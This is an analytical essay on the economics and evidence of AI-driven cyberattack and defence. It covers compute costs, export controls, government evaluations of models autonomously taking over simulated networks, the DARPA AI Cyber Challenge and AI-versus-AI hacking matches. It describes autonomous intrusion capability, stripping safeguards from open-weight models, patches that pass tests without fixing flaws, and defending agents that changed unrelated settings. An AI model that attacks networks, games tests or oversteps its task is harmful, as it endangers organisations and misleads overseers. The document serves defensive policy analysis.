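In the model, full-speed development has a 75 per cent probability of ending in catastrophe in one case and 25 per cent in another. Diverting compute from customers to safety research, mostly early on, reduces these to 51 and 14 per cent. The figures depend heavily on assumptions about how well safety research works, and they concern the dangers of advanced AI generally. Gan's result about commitments is more useful here. Among the constant shares he tested, fixing the share before anyone knows how well safety research will work makes the outcome only slightly worse, unless that research also speeds up capabilities. This supports early pledges and is another reason to worry about research that advances both safety and capabilities.

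### The access effect and the performance effect

Keeping compute from attackers can delay them, but costs keep falling. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, give a simple model of why. A developer spends i dollars on training, and the price of chips determines how many operations, b, this buys:

b = f_h(i)

The quality of the developer's algorithms then determines the performance, p, of the trained model:

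p = f_a(b) = f_a(f_h(i))

Cheaper chips and algorithms that achieve more with each operation have two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less each year, so more people can afford it. For example, training a model to recognise images with 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given budget buys a better model each year, so the biggest spenders usually develop models with new abilities first.

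Pilz and colleagues illustrate this with a large developer, a medium-sized company and an individual, none of whom can at first afford a model with a certain ability. The large developer can afford one after one round of improvements, the company after two and the individual after three. By then the large developer has moved on to models the other two cannot afford.

Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years, and that the compute needed for a given performance in image recognition halves every nine months. Together, these trends cut the cost of training a model to a given performance by a factor of about 3.6 a year. At that rate, if a dangerous ability first costs $100 million, a company with $10 million could afford it after roughly 1.8 years and a gang with $100,000 after roughly 5.4 years. Models for tasks other than image recognition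 may improve at different rates.

Now suppose a government manages to make compute ten times as expensive for the gang. The gang has to wait another 1.8 years. If compute only becomes twice as expensive, the extra wait is about six and a half months. In general, raising the attackers' costs by a factor of k delays them by

log k / log 3.6 years.

Each further year of delay therefore requires another 3.6-fold increase in their costs, and no finite increase stops them for good.

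The delay is valuable if defenders use it. The developer with the strongest model can find and repair software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. Even if models stop improving at a task and smaller developers catch up in quality, the large developer can run many more copies. But Pilz and colleagues warn that a lead may not be enough in fields that favour attack. For example, an excellent protein model might not find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a slightly worse model. The lead is also smaller against a hostile state, which can train models close to the best.

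We also can't assume that the leaders will spend their head start on defence. Pilz and colleagues think governments may have to commission the work. Governments may also have to permit it, because a defensive system might need to enter sensitive networks or read private messages. Agreeing a contract or passing a law would use up part of the head start.

The basic model assumes that people can use only the models they train themselves, but an attacker can also rent a model, steal its weights or download them if the developer publishes them. In the example, if the developer published the weights on the first day, the gang's wait would fall from 5.4 years to the time it takes to download them and find chips to run the model on. Someone who already has the weights needs no training budget, so restrictions on training can no longer stop them from using the model.

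### Identity checks at cloud providers

Banks have to know who their customers are, and cloud providers could have a similar duty. Pilz and colleagues suggest that large providers check customers' identities, watch for suspicious activity and prepare ways to shut down a model that is causing harm. Providers already know how many chips each customer uses and for how long, because they bill for that use. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would require American providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report some large training runs. A year later it had not adopted the rule.

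These checks would work best against an attacker who needs thousands of chips for months, because such a customer is conspicuous and has to pay a large bill. An attacker who needs less compute can use a stolen identity, break into someone else's account or go to a provider in a country without the rule. Sastry and colleagues point out that a provider can expel intruders once it notices them, but a short job may be finished by then.

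### Export controls

The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In January 2025 it issued rules that would have extended the limits to most of the world, then withdrew them in May, before companies had to comply. The controls mainly target a rival state, although Puri (2026) notes in *Small models, big threats* that they are also meant, at least partly, to prevent the misuse of advanced models.

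Export controls matter most to the balance of compute between countries. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the American advantage over China at about nine to one, and considers the failure of export controls among the ways that advantage could weaken. Most compute in both countries is used for neither attack nor defence, and criminals in the US can buy chips that hospitals in China cannot, so the figure is not a ratio of defence to attack.

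### Attackers who need very little compute

Identity checks and export controls both assume that a misuser needs enough compute to be noticed. Puri, a researcher at RAND, tested this assumption on past cases of disinformation, targeted phishing (fraudulent messages written for a particular victim), voice cloning and faked images. He broke each case into the texts, pictures and recordings that an AI model would have to generate, and measured the compute each item took on an Nvidia V100, an older data-centre chip. He then ran simulations that varied factors such as message length and image resolution.

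Most of the campaigns could run on a single V100 or a powerful Apple desktop, neither of which was under export controls. Ten V100s would have covered the highest estimates for all of them, and Puri found that such a system would cost only thousands of dollars second-hand. Cloud providers and customs officers are unlikely to notice a purchase of that size.

Lowering the threshold at which controls apply would restrict some ordinary uses of AI before it stopped the harmful campaigns Puri studied. He measured the compute needed to predict protein structures, transcribe calls and train spam detectors, among other uses, and each needed more than any of those campaigns. A limit low enough to stop a phishing gang would also stop a company from training a filter against the gang's messages.

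Puri assumed these campaigns would use models with fewer than 30 billion parameters (another word for weights), and he accepts that nobody has fully shown that models this small can run all the campaigns successfully. But using scores for more than 5,000 open-weight models, he found that the size needed for a given result on standard tests had fallen about tenfold in a year. Scores can exaggerate a model's usefulness, because developers sometimes tune models to the tests.

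His results do not apply to every kind of attack. Searching a large body of software for new flaws can use almost any amount of compute, so an attacker who wants to find them faster than defenders do may still need a great deal. Biological attacks may need far less. Pilz and colleagues point out that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of the compute used to train GPT-3. A specialised model that helped to design pathogens might need as little, and rules for the largest training runs would then miss it.

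### Would scarcer compute make us safer?

Some researchers see a case for making compute more expensive for everyone. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* summarises a model by Robert Trager, Nicholas Emery-Xu and a co-author in which competing developers divide their spending between safety and performance. Safety lowers the chance of a disaster, while performance helps a developer beat its rivals. If AI becomes much harder to make safe as it becomes more powerful, cheaper compute reduces safety because performance outpaces it, so more expensive compute helps. If safety instead gains more than performance when developers spend more on both, cheaper compute is better.

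Subsidies can also backfire in this model. Developers take more risks when the race is close than when one of them is far ahead, so helping a developer that is slightly behind can make both it and the leader less careful. Even a subsidy for the most safety-conscious developer may push its rivals to take more risks. The researchers think it is probably much better to make subsidies conditional, for example by offering a discount to developers that pass a safety audit.

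The model covers disasters that developers cause, not outsiders' misuse of what developers build. The argument for scarcity as a defence against misuse is that it slows the access effect and gives defenders time for slow work, such as getting hospitals to install patches.

But defenders buy their compute in the same market. In the earlier example, defenders had 200 units and attackers had 10. If the price doubles and both sides can afford only half as much, they have 100 and 5, and the ratio is still 20 to 1. If the attackers steal their compute, they keep all 10 units and the ratio falls to 10 to 1. The higher price would also barely affect attackers who need only a few second-hand chips.

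Defence can also require a minimum amount of compute. If checking all of a country's hospital software before the next attack takes 150 units, defenders with 200 can finish the job and defenders with 100 cannot, whatever the ratio of defensive to offensive compute. Socher's hope of finding and closing every weak point likewise depends on cheap compute. A regulator that moves compute from a developer's customers to its safety research, as in Gan's model, can leave defenders below the minimum, because those customers include the security teams of hospitals and banks.

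Making compute scarce for everyone is therefore much harder to justify as a defence against misuse than as a defence against reckless developers. Credits for defenders avoid the problem because they give defenders more compute without giving attackers more, as long as the provider can tell them apart.

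## A simulated network attack and the argument about outspending attackers

Anyone buying compute for defenders needs some idea of how far an attacker can get with a given amount. In April 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measured this in a simulated attack on a company's network. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes how Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had released only to selected organisations, took over the network without human help.

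### The April test

The simulated network, called The Last Ones, has about 20 computers in four sections. Taking it over requires 32 steps, starting with a survey of the network, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. AISI staff deliberately left a chain of weaknesses for the model to find and started each attempt from inside the network, so the model did not have to break in first.

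AISI gave Mythos Preview ten attempts with a budget of 100 million tokens each. The model completed the whole attack in three of them and averaged 22 steps across all ten. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished. Mythos Preview was still making progress when it reached the budget limit, and AISI expected it to do better with more tokens. The Decoder, an AI news site, reported that no model AISI tested had completed the attack with fewer than 30 million tokens.

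The network was an easy target because nobody was monitoring it, it had no defensive software, and the model faced no penalty for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could take over small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but AISI could not say how the model would do against well-defended ones. The model failed at a second simulated attack, Cooling Tower, which involves industrial equipment, although it got stuck on the ordinary computers, not the industrial controls.

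### What a completed attack costs

AISI gave no price for these attempts. The technology writer Drew Breunig, in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, put the cost at $12,500 per attempt, or $125,000 for all ten. An attacker also has to pay for failed attempts, so the useful figure is the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. The AI security company Irregular has proposed this measure. Three of the ten attempts succeeded, so the cost per success was about $42,000.

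Breunig's estimate is probably much too high. It implies a price of $125 per million tokens, whereas AISI later put the cost of a 100-million-token attempt with Claude Opus 4.6 at roughly $85, or 85 cents per million. A model working on a long task uses most of its tokens to reread what it has already done, and providers usually charge far less for that than for new text. Even if Mythos Preview cost ten times as much as Opus, an attempt would cost $850 and a completed attack about $2,800.

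The difference in cost matters because an attacker could hire a person instead. An expert would need 20 hours to do the same work, so at $42,000 the model costs $2,100 per expert hour, and a criminal could probably find someone cheaper. At $2,800 it costs $140 per expert hour, and the attacker can run as many copies as the budget allows.

### Results since April

A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in three of ten. By August the best hosted model had reached seven of ten.

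In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the best open-weight models performed about as well as hosted models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. The strongest open-weight model at the time, GLM-5.2, completed an average of 11 steps of the network attack.

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 the same month and planned to publish its weights within two weeks. AISI tested it with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, about three months after Mythos Preview first did so. It was much less reliable than the leading American models, averaging 17 steps compared with their 28.5. It was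 also much worse at writing exploits. Given 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never ran code of its choosing on the target, whereas the best models did so for 20 flaws on average. Defenders' head start from hosted models therefore seems shorter for attacks on weak networks than for the hardest exploits.

The latest and most worrying result came on 1 December, when AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described a harder network, with stronger security controls and no attack route deliberately built in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 of its attempts that finished. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. AISI ran all three without the safeguards that limit hacking in the public versions.

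These attacks were cheap. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median attack took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. Since every finished attempt succeeded, the cost per success is close to the cost per attempt. AISI had spent five months building the network and expected it to stay difficult for much longer.

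Zero Energy is still easier to attack than many real companies, because it had automated security controls but no security team to respond to an intrusion. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that a setup error gave the models more internal access than AISI intended, so they began roughly where an intruder with a foothold would, but with no login details and no internet access. The December result therefore removes one of the main doubts about the April test, that the model was only following a path someone had set up for it, but it doesn't show how a model would perform against human defenders.

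### Breunig: spend more than the attacker

Breunig concluded from the April results that if a model keeps finding ways in for as long as someone pays for tokens, defenders have to spend more tokens finding flaws than attackers will spend. He wrote that defenders "don't get points for being clever" and win "by paying more."

Breunig compared this to proof of work, the system that secures Bitcoin and some other cryptocurrencies. Computers compete to guess a number that gives a particular kind of result when put through a fixed calculation. Every guess is equally likely to succeed, so whoever can afford the most guesses wins most often. He thinks searching for flaws has become a similar lottery, in which each token paid for gives another chance of finding one.

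On this view, the market value of an exploit determines how much defence costs. A criminal who can sell an exploit for $50,000 has no reason to spend more than that looking for one, so a defender who has spent slightly more on the same search should be fairly safe. Cheaper tokens would not lower the cost of defence, because both sides could buy more of them. The argument applies to criminals seeking profit, but a hostile government may value a break-in at far more than any market price.

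Breunig expects software companies to add a third stage after writing and reviewing a program, in which AI searches it for exploits until the budget runs out. He also thinks the argument strengthens the case for open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Some programmers had begun to argue that companies should have AI write their own versions of small shared components, because a criminal who tampers with a shared component can reach everyone who uses it. Breunig replied that companies that rely on the same code can pool what they spend on securing it.

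Suppose 1,000 companies can each spend $1,000 searching for flaws. If each has its own version of a component, an attacker with $2,000 can outspend any one of them. If they all use the same component and share the cost of searching it, the attacker needs more than $1 million to outspend them.

Breunig notes that a flaw in widely used code is also worth more to attackers. Suppose each of 1,000 companies can spend $1,000 on defence, and breaking into each is worth $5,000. A flaw in a component they all use could then be worth $5 million, which is five times their pooled $1 million, the same ratio as when each company defends itself alone. Pooling should still help, since an attacker is unlikely to rob all 1,000 companies before someone notices the flaw and patches it. But each company also has a reason to let the others pay for the shared defence.

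### Sanfilippo: a weak model never finds some flaws

Salvatore Sanfilippo, the programmer who created the Redis database, replied on his blog, antirez, that proof of work is the wrong comparison. In proof of work, enough guesses will always produce an answer. When a model searches a program, different runs explore different possibilities at first, but the program has only so many meaningful paths and the model can generate only so many ideas about them. After enough runs, further runs repeat earlier ones, and the model's intelligence limits the search.

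His example is a flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw is in the code for SACK, which lets one computer tell another which pieces of data have arrived. To understand it, a model has to combine three facts that each look harmless or unremarkable alone: the program doesn't check where a range of data begins, a number can grow too large for the space reserved for it, and these two mistakes together lead the program into a branch it should never enter in that state.

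Sanfilippo tried weaker models on this code and found that they sometimes reported one or two of the mistakes, but only because the code resembled common errors. They could not explain how the mistakes combined or write an exploit. Somewhat better models were less likely to report anything, because they made fewer false guesses but still did not understand the flaw. He concluded that "better models, and faster access to such models, will win".

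This is one programmer's experience with one flaw, and he published no count of his trials. However, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives him some support. It compared models on security tasks with budgets of up to 50 million tokens and found that newer models gained much more from larger budgets than older ones did. If tokens were all that mattered, the older models would have kept improving too.

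The same research qualifies Breunig's claim that the models in the April test showed no sign of diminishing returns. AISI found that each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by about the same amount. If a doubling adds five percentage points, going from 50 to 100 million tokens adds five points for 50 million extra tokens, but the next five points take another 100 million and the five after that take another 200 million. The return on each additional dollar therefore shrinks. Past a certain budget, the cost per success rises, because the extra tokens go to attempts in which the model has already made a fatal mistake.

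GPT-5.6 Sol's failure on Zero Energy also seems to support Sanfilippo, but AISI says the model might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions. Giving a cheap model the same budget as an expensive one, rather than the same number of tokens, would be a good test of Sanfilippo's disagreement with Breunig. A 100-million-token attempt with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro cost AISI an estimated $1.19, so the $85 for one Opus attempt would buy about 70 attempts with DeepSeek. Sanfilippo would be right about a step that stopped all 70 attempts, and Breunig would be right if a few got past it.

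### When both sides search more

Breunig and Sanfilippo were arguing about whether money or intelligence matters more. Seven years earlier, Garfinkel and Dafoe, two researchers at the University of Oxford, had asked what happens when neither side has an advantage and both search more. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (2019), they found that growth on both sides helps attackers at first and defenders later, a pattern they called offensive-then-defensive scaling.

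Their model concerns flaws that an attacker finds and the defender does not. Let N be the number of flaws in a system, A the number the attacker's effort is enough to find, and D the same for the defender. The number of usable flaws the attacker can expect to end up with is

S = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

The number of usable flaws the attacker can expect is the number it finds multiplied by the share of all flaws that the defender has missed. In a system with ten flaws, if each side finds one, the attacker can expect 0.9 usable flaws, because the two sides have probably found different ones. This rises to 2.5 if each side finds five, then falls to 0.9 if each finds nine and to zero if each finds all ten.

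This means that the safe ratio, the lead in compute that defenders need, depends on how thoroughly both sides have searched, whereas Barak's argument treats it as roughly fixed. Suppose defence holds as long as the attacker can expect less than one usable flaw. A defender who makes enough effort to find five of the ten flaws fails once the attacker makes enough to find two, so this defender needs a lead of more than 2.5 to 1. A defender who finds nine fails only when the attacker finds all ten, and so can hold with slightly less effort than the attacker.

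Garfinkel and Dafoe compare this pattern to a wall along a border. A wall along half the border does little good because attackers can go round it, but a wall twice as long leaves no gap. France left such a gap by not extending its Maginot Line fortifications along the Belgian border, and Germany made critical use of it in 1940.

But more spending on both sides does not always eventually favour defence. If each interceptor has a 50 per cent chance of destroying the missile it aims at, ten interceptors against ten missiles let five through on average, and 100 against 100 let 50 through. The defender would need enough interceptors to block every path through the air, and Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that this is possible. Software is more promising for defenders because it has a limited number of flaws and a repaired flaw stays repaired. Garfinkel and Dafoe left fraudulent messages, which exploit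 people rather than code, for later work.

### A program with 100 flaws

In a slightly more realistic example, both sides can waste effort by finding the same flaw more than once. Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and each run of an AI model has a 2% chance of finding any given flaw. The defender searches first and repairs every flaw it finds. The attacker then searches with the same model and the same number of runs, n.

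The chance that the defender misses a given flaw in n runs is 0.98^n, and the chance that the attacker finds it is 1 − 0.98^n. The attacker can therefore expect to find

100 × 0.98^n × (1 − 0.98^n)

unrepaired flaws. With 5 runs each, this is about 9. The defender has repaired only about ten flaws, so nearly everything the attacker finds still works. With 34 runs each, it reaches its maximum of about 25, because each side finds about half the flaws and a quarter of the total falls to the attacker alone. With 200 runs each, the defender has left fewer than two flaws, so the attacker finds fewer than two.

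Breunig's rule fails in both directions here, because the defender's protection depends on how much of the program it has already searched. If the defender makes 34 runs and the attacker makes 17, the defender has outspent the attacker two to one, but the attacker still finds about 15 unrepaired flaws. If the defender makes 200 runs, an attacker who makes 2,000 has spent ten times as much but finds fewer than two unrepaired flaws, because almost none are left.

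This also strengthens the argument for shared code. Sharing makes a program a more valuable target but also better defended, so attackers and defenders both search it more for vulnerabilities. In this model, enough extra searching by both sides favours the defender, even if the ratio of their efforts stays the same.

Now suppose Sanfilippo is right and the attacker has a better model. Of the 100 flaws, ten are too subtle for the defender's model ever to find, but the attacker's model finds them as easily as the other 90. The last column below shows the result.

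| Runs by each side | Unrepaired flaws found by the attacker, same model | Unrepaired flaws found by the attacker, better model |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.7 | 8.8 |
| 34 | 25.0 | 27.5 |
| 200 | 1.7 | 11.4 |
| 1,000 | fewer than 0.001 | 10.0 |

The better model makes hardly any difference at 5 runs, because the defender has missed most of the easy flaws as well, but it makes a large difference at 200. With the weaker model, more searching removes the last of the 90 ordinary flaws but none of the other ten, so even a defender with unlimited money still loses. Breunig's advice is therefore most useful to organisations that have hardly begun to search, and Sanfilippo's to those that have already searched thoroughly.

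A defender with the better model benefits later. The attacker's weaker model could not have found the ten subtle flaws, so repairing them does not stop today's attacks. But attackers will eventually get a model that can find them, and AISI's July estimate suggests that this takes four to seven months for open-weight models. A defender who completes 200 runs in that time will leave fewer than two of the 100 flaws for attackers to find.

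### What the example assumes

The result depends heavily on the assumption that the defender repairs flaws instantly. After 200 runs, the defender has found about 98 of the flaws. If it has repaired only half of them when the attacker arrives, the attacker finds about 50 that it can still exploit. That is twice as many as in the worst case with instant repair, when each side made only 34 runs. Real repairs are often slow, and a defender that cannot repair flaws as fast as it finds them gains little from searching more.

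It also assumes a fixed set of flaws, although programmers keep changing their programs. Suppose an update adds 20 flaws and both sides start searching it on the day of release. After 34 runs each, the attacker has found about five new flaws that the defender has missed, however thoroughly the defender had searched the old code. The defender can avoid this by making 200 runs before releasing the update, which would leave the attacker less than half a flaw on average. This is the best reason for the extra stage that Breunig recommends. An attacker cannot search new code before its release, unless it is open source and its developers work in public. Garfinkel and Dafoe's optimism about the long run depends on the same condition, that defenders find flaws faster than programmers add new ones.

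When both sides use the same model, they tend to find the same flaws, which favours the defender. The example assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find and that each run is independent. Suppose instead that each run has a 0.04 probability of finding each of 50 flaws, and that neither side's model can find the other 50. The average probability is still 0.02, but after each side has done 34 runs, the attacker has found about 9 unrepaired flaws instead of 25. Such overlap also favours the defender in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, and they suggested that highly optimised tools might overlap more than human searchers do. The other 50 flaws remain in the program, however, and the first side to get a model that can find them will initially be the only side able to do so.

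## Contests between automated attackers and defenders

The example of the 100 flaws assumes that AI systems can find and repair flaws in real programs. Two sets of contests in 2025 tested this. In the first, automated systems tried to find and patch flaws that the organisers had planted. In the second, AI agents tried to break into each other's computers while defending their own.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

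DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025. Seven of the 42 teams reached the final in August 2025. Each had built a cyber reasoning system, a program that combines language models with older security tools to find and repair flaws without human help. The fullest account is *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study whose authors include contestants and organisers.

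The systems worked without human help for about 143 hours on 24 open-source programs written in C or Java, including curl, which transfers data over the internet, and several programs used in healthcare. Each team could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models. The organisers planted 63 flaws in the programs. They wrote most of these by hand, basing them on past flaws, so that no language model could have learned the answers in training. In a third of the scored tasks, a flaw could be anywhere in the program. In the others, the system received a recent change to the code and had to determine whether the change had introduced a flaw.

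The organisers set the points by how much of a developer's time a submission would save or waste. An input that proved a flaw existed by triggering it earned one or two points. A working patch earned three to six, and a correct judgement on a report from another security tool earned at most one. A team could also bundle its findings about the same flaw, gaining up to seven points if the bundle was right and losing up to seven if it was wrong. Late submissions earned half as much as immediate ones, and a system that was wrong half the time lost 6 per cent of its points for that task.

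DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the teams in the final found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86 per cent) and patched 43 (68 per cent). The agency first announced 77 and 61 per cent, then corrected the number of planted flaws from 70 to 63. In the semifinal a year earlier, the figures were 37 and 25 per cent. The final's figures combine the results of seven systems, counting a flaw if any one of them found it, so an organisation that runs a single system should expect less.

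DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task. Slides from the *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* by Trail of Bits, the company that came second, define this as the cost of any one successful submission, including a judgement on someone else's report, rather than the cost of repairing a flaw. According to the slides, total spending was about $359,000, or roughly $8,300 for each planted flaw that at least one team patched. Much of that paid for seven systems to search the same code, so one owner running one system might pay less per flaw. These figures exclude the two years of engineering beforehand.

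Because the programs were real, the systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 at the time, one of which the program's maintainers had found and patched independently. The teams produced patches for 11 of the 12 flaws in Java programs and for none of the six in C. These 18 are stronger evidence than the planted flaws because no organiser had arranged for anyone to find them.

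### Reliability and wrong patches

Team Atlanta won with 393 points to Trail of Bits' 219, but much of its lead came after its two closest rivals' systems had stopped working. To see how hard the tasks were, Zhang and colleagues ran some basic techniques on them under ideal conditions. Fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs until one makes it malfunction, alone found 34 of the 63 flaws. Two simple patching agents, each given proof of every flaw, correctly repaired 31 and 33 of them. A system that applied such techniques reliably would have finished in the top three.

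Language models did help the finalists, who found 22 flaws that fuzzing missed, 15 of them in tasks that pointed to a recent change. Some of these flaws appear only when the program receives a specific kind of input, such as a correctly formatted spreadsheet. Fuzzing's random alterations almost never produce such input, but a model that has read the code can write it.

The patches are more worrying, because human reviewers rejected 38 per cent of one simple agent's patches and 46 per cent of the other's, even though all of these had passed every automatic test. Some patches stopped the crash without removing its cause, for example by putting an arbitrary limit on a loop that should have ended by itself. Others changed what the program did in ways the tests did not cover. The finalists' patch accuracy ranged from 23 per cent for one team to 100 per cent for another that filtered its patches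 strictly. An owner who installs a wrong patch may also stop looking for the flaw.

### What became of the tools

All seven teams published their systems for anyone to use. Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *OSS-CRS* that, over half a year later, the systems were still largely unusable outside the teams that had built them. The teams had designed them for the contest's cloud environment, which no longer existed, and the winning system needed more than 20 rented machines. The teams had also built each system as a single block, so nobody could easily combine one team's search with another's patching.

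Chin and colleagues, several of them from one of the universities behind Team Atlanta, adapted the winning system to run without that environment. It then found ten previously unknown bugs in eight open-source projects, three of them serious. In April 2026, Diecks announced in *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* that the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) would take on Chin and colleagues' framework. OpenSSF now hosts a second tool from the contest.

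The top three teams shared $8.5 million in prizes. DARPA and its partner agency also offered $1.4 million to help with adoption. This money would go to teams that showed they had deployed their systems in critical infrastructure, according to The Record's *AI Cyber Challenge winners at DEF CON 2025*. Outsiders could make little use of the systems, so spending a larger share on adoption might have protected more people.

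### Twenty-three matches

The AI Cyber Challenge had no attackers, so it could show that automated defence works but not whether it keeps up with attackers. In *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) ran 23 matches between two teams of AI agents on Hack The Box, a platform where people practise hacking. Each team had one agent to defend its own computer and another to attack the opponent's, and the two computers had the same flaws. The defending agent had full administrator access to its computer, while the attacking agent knew only its target's address. Every agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4, and each match lasted 15 minutes.

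Each match had two teams, giving 46 attempts at attack and 46 at defence. Attackers got into the target in 13 attempts (28.3 per cent), and defenders patched at least one flaw in 25 (54.3 per cent). The share of all flaws that defenders patched is unknown, because Hack The Box does not list the flaws in its machines. If attack and defence were equally likely to succeed, a gap this large would arise by chance about 2 per cent of the time.

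But a defender who patches one flaw may leave another open or break the service it is protecting. Balassone and colleagues therefore also used two stricter measures of successful defence. The first required the service to stay fully available throughout, and the second also required the attacker to be kept out. The table shows these results, with two further counts taken from their match records.

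| What counts as success | Cases out of 46 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker gets in | 13 | 28% |
| The defender patches at least one flaw | 25 | 54% |
| The defender patches a flaw and the service keeps running | 11 | 24% |
| The defender patches a flaw, the service keeps running and nobody gets in | 7 | 15% |
| Nobody gets in | 33 | 72% |
| Nobody gets in and the service keeps running | 18 | 39% |

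Defence beats attack in the second row and trails it in the third and fourth, though neither of those smaller differences is statistically significant. With only 23 matches, the data on the strictest measure are compatible with anything from a lead of 4 percentage points for defenders to one of 30 for attackers, so they do not rule out a large advantage for attack.

The last row is probably closest to what a hospital wants, which is to keep intruders out and its computers working, however many patches its agent installs. By that measure, defenders did better than attackers. However, in 11 of the 18 cases the defending agent had patched nothing, and the machine was safe only because the attacking agent had failed. A better attacker would have broken into some of those machines.

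The definition of a successful attack matters just as much. Of the 13 attackers that got in, six captured a file that showed they controlled an ordinary user's account, and only one gained full control of the machine. If only full control counts as success, defenders won even under the strictest rules, by seven cases to one.

Balassone works for Alias Robotics, which developed the software behind the agents, and the study ends with a call for defenders to adopt that software. People sometimes had to redirect the agents, so the matches were not fully automated.

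### One success is enough

The argument that AI favours attackers rests on differences between attackers and defenders that are mostly absent in a contest between equals. Balassone and colleagues first note that an attacker needs only one working exploit, while a defender must stop them all. They also list slow repairs, defenders' need for reliable tools and attackers' freedom to fail and try again.

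The economics are simple. If an attempt costs c, succeeds with probability p and brings in g when it does, attacking pays whenever

p × g > c.

Running both of a team's agents for a match cost about $4. At that price, an attacker who earns $1,000 from each break-in makes a profit if more than one attempt in 250 succeeds. Trying 10,000 small firms would cost $40,000, and a success rate of 1 per cent would yield 100 break-ins worth $100,000. Attacks can therefore be profitable even against a defence that works 99 per cent of the time, which is very good protection for any one firm.

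Defenders can tolerate failure less than attackers can. A hospital, for example, could hardly use an agent that disrupts its services while fixing a flaw. In 14 of the 25 cases where an agent patched a flaw, the service lost some availability. Agents also often changed unrelated settings, such as those for remote login.

Balassone and colleagues found no clear advantage for attackers when both sides worked on the same targets under the same conditions. This counts against the view that AI models are inherently better at attack. It does not answer the economic argument, because each attacking agent had only one target and 15 minutes, so it could not give up on a difficult machine and move on to thousands of easier ones.

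A better reply is that a break-in is usually only the beginning of an attack, and each later step gives the defender a chance to notice. If an attack has k steps and the defender detects each with probability q, the attacker completes it unnoticed with probability

(1 − q)^k.

AISI's first simulated network attack took 32 steps, and a defender would need to detect only one of them. If each step carried a 5 per cent chance of detection, an attacker would finish unnoticed about 19 per cent of the time. With a 10 per cent chance, that would fall to about 3 per cent.

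The formula assumes that the chances of detection are independent, which favours defenders. In the match where an attacking agent gained full control, it found a password in a file on an open server, logged in and then exploited a program that had too many permissions. A security team that mistakes an intruder for a member of staff at login may well keep making the same mistake. Detection also stops an attack only if someone responds before it is over, and faster attackers leave less time to respond.

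Some evidence suggests that an AI system can respond to attacks itself. Mayoral-Vilches (2026), in *Certifying Ghosts*, reports that attacks fully took over a humanoid robot and a robotic lawn mower when the machines were undefended, but that an automated defender contained the same attacks. Mayoral-Vilches also works for Alias Robotics, and a comparison with no defence at all sets a low standard.

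### Building attackers in order to defend

In *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) accept the economic argument and conclude that defenders need attacking agents of their own, to learn how attacks will unfold and which flaws attackers will actually use. They argue that a shortage of skilled people has protected most organisations for years, because criminals save their few experts for valuable targets and use crude automated tools on everyone else. AI agents remove that protection by making it cheap to tailor attacks to each victim. Training models to refuse harmful requests will not restore it, they argue, because attackers can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model.

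One proposal has three steps. Researchers should first build tests that cover every stage of an attack, including stages that existing tests neglect, such as combining several exploits. They should then train agents through practice in simulated networks instead of giving them fixed procedures. Hacking suits this training because an exploit either works or it doesn't, so the agent gets a clear signal. Finally, developers should keep the attacking agents inside isolated, audited networks. They would use records of the attacks to write patches and to train separate agents that only detect and repair flaws, and would release only these defensive agents.

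The obvious objection to building agents that attack on defenders' behalf is that they would work just as well for criminals. Zhuo and colleagues concede that keeping such agents away from real attackers is a significant challenge. They doubt that safety training would be enough and suggest controlling access instead. But earlier in the paper they argue that access controls fail because even restricted models can leak or be copied. If that is a good reason to expect criminals to obtain powerful models, it also applies to these agents.

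The strongest argument offered for the plan is that an agent kept inside a laboratory is easier to guard than a product with millions of users. That seems right, although the agent would also be much more valuable to steal. The line between attacking and defensive agents is also less clear than the plan requires. Teams in the AI Cyber Challenge built systems to repair software and then released them to the public. But these systems proved each flaw by producing an input that triggered it, which is often the first part of an exploit.

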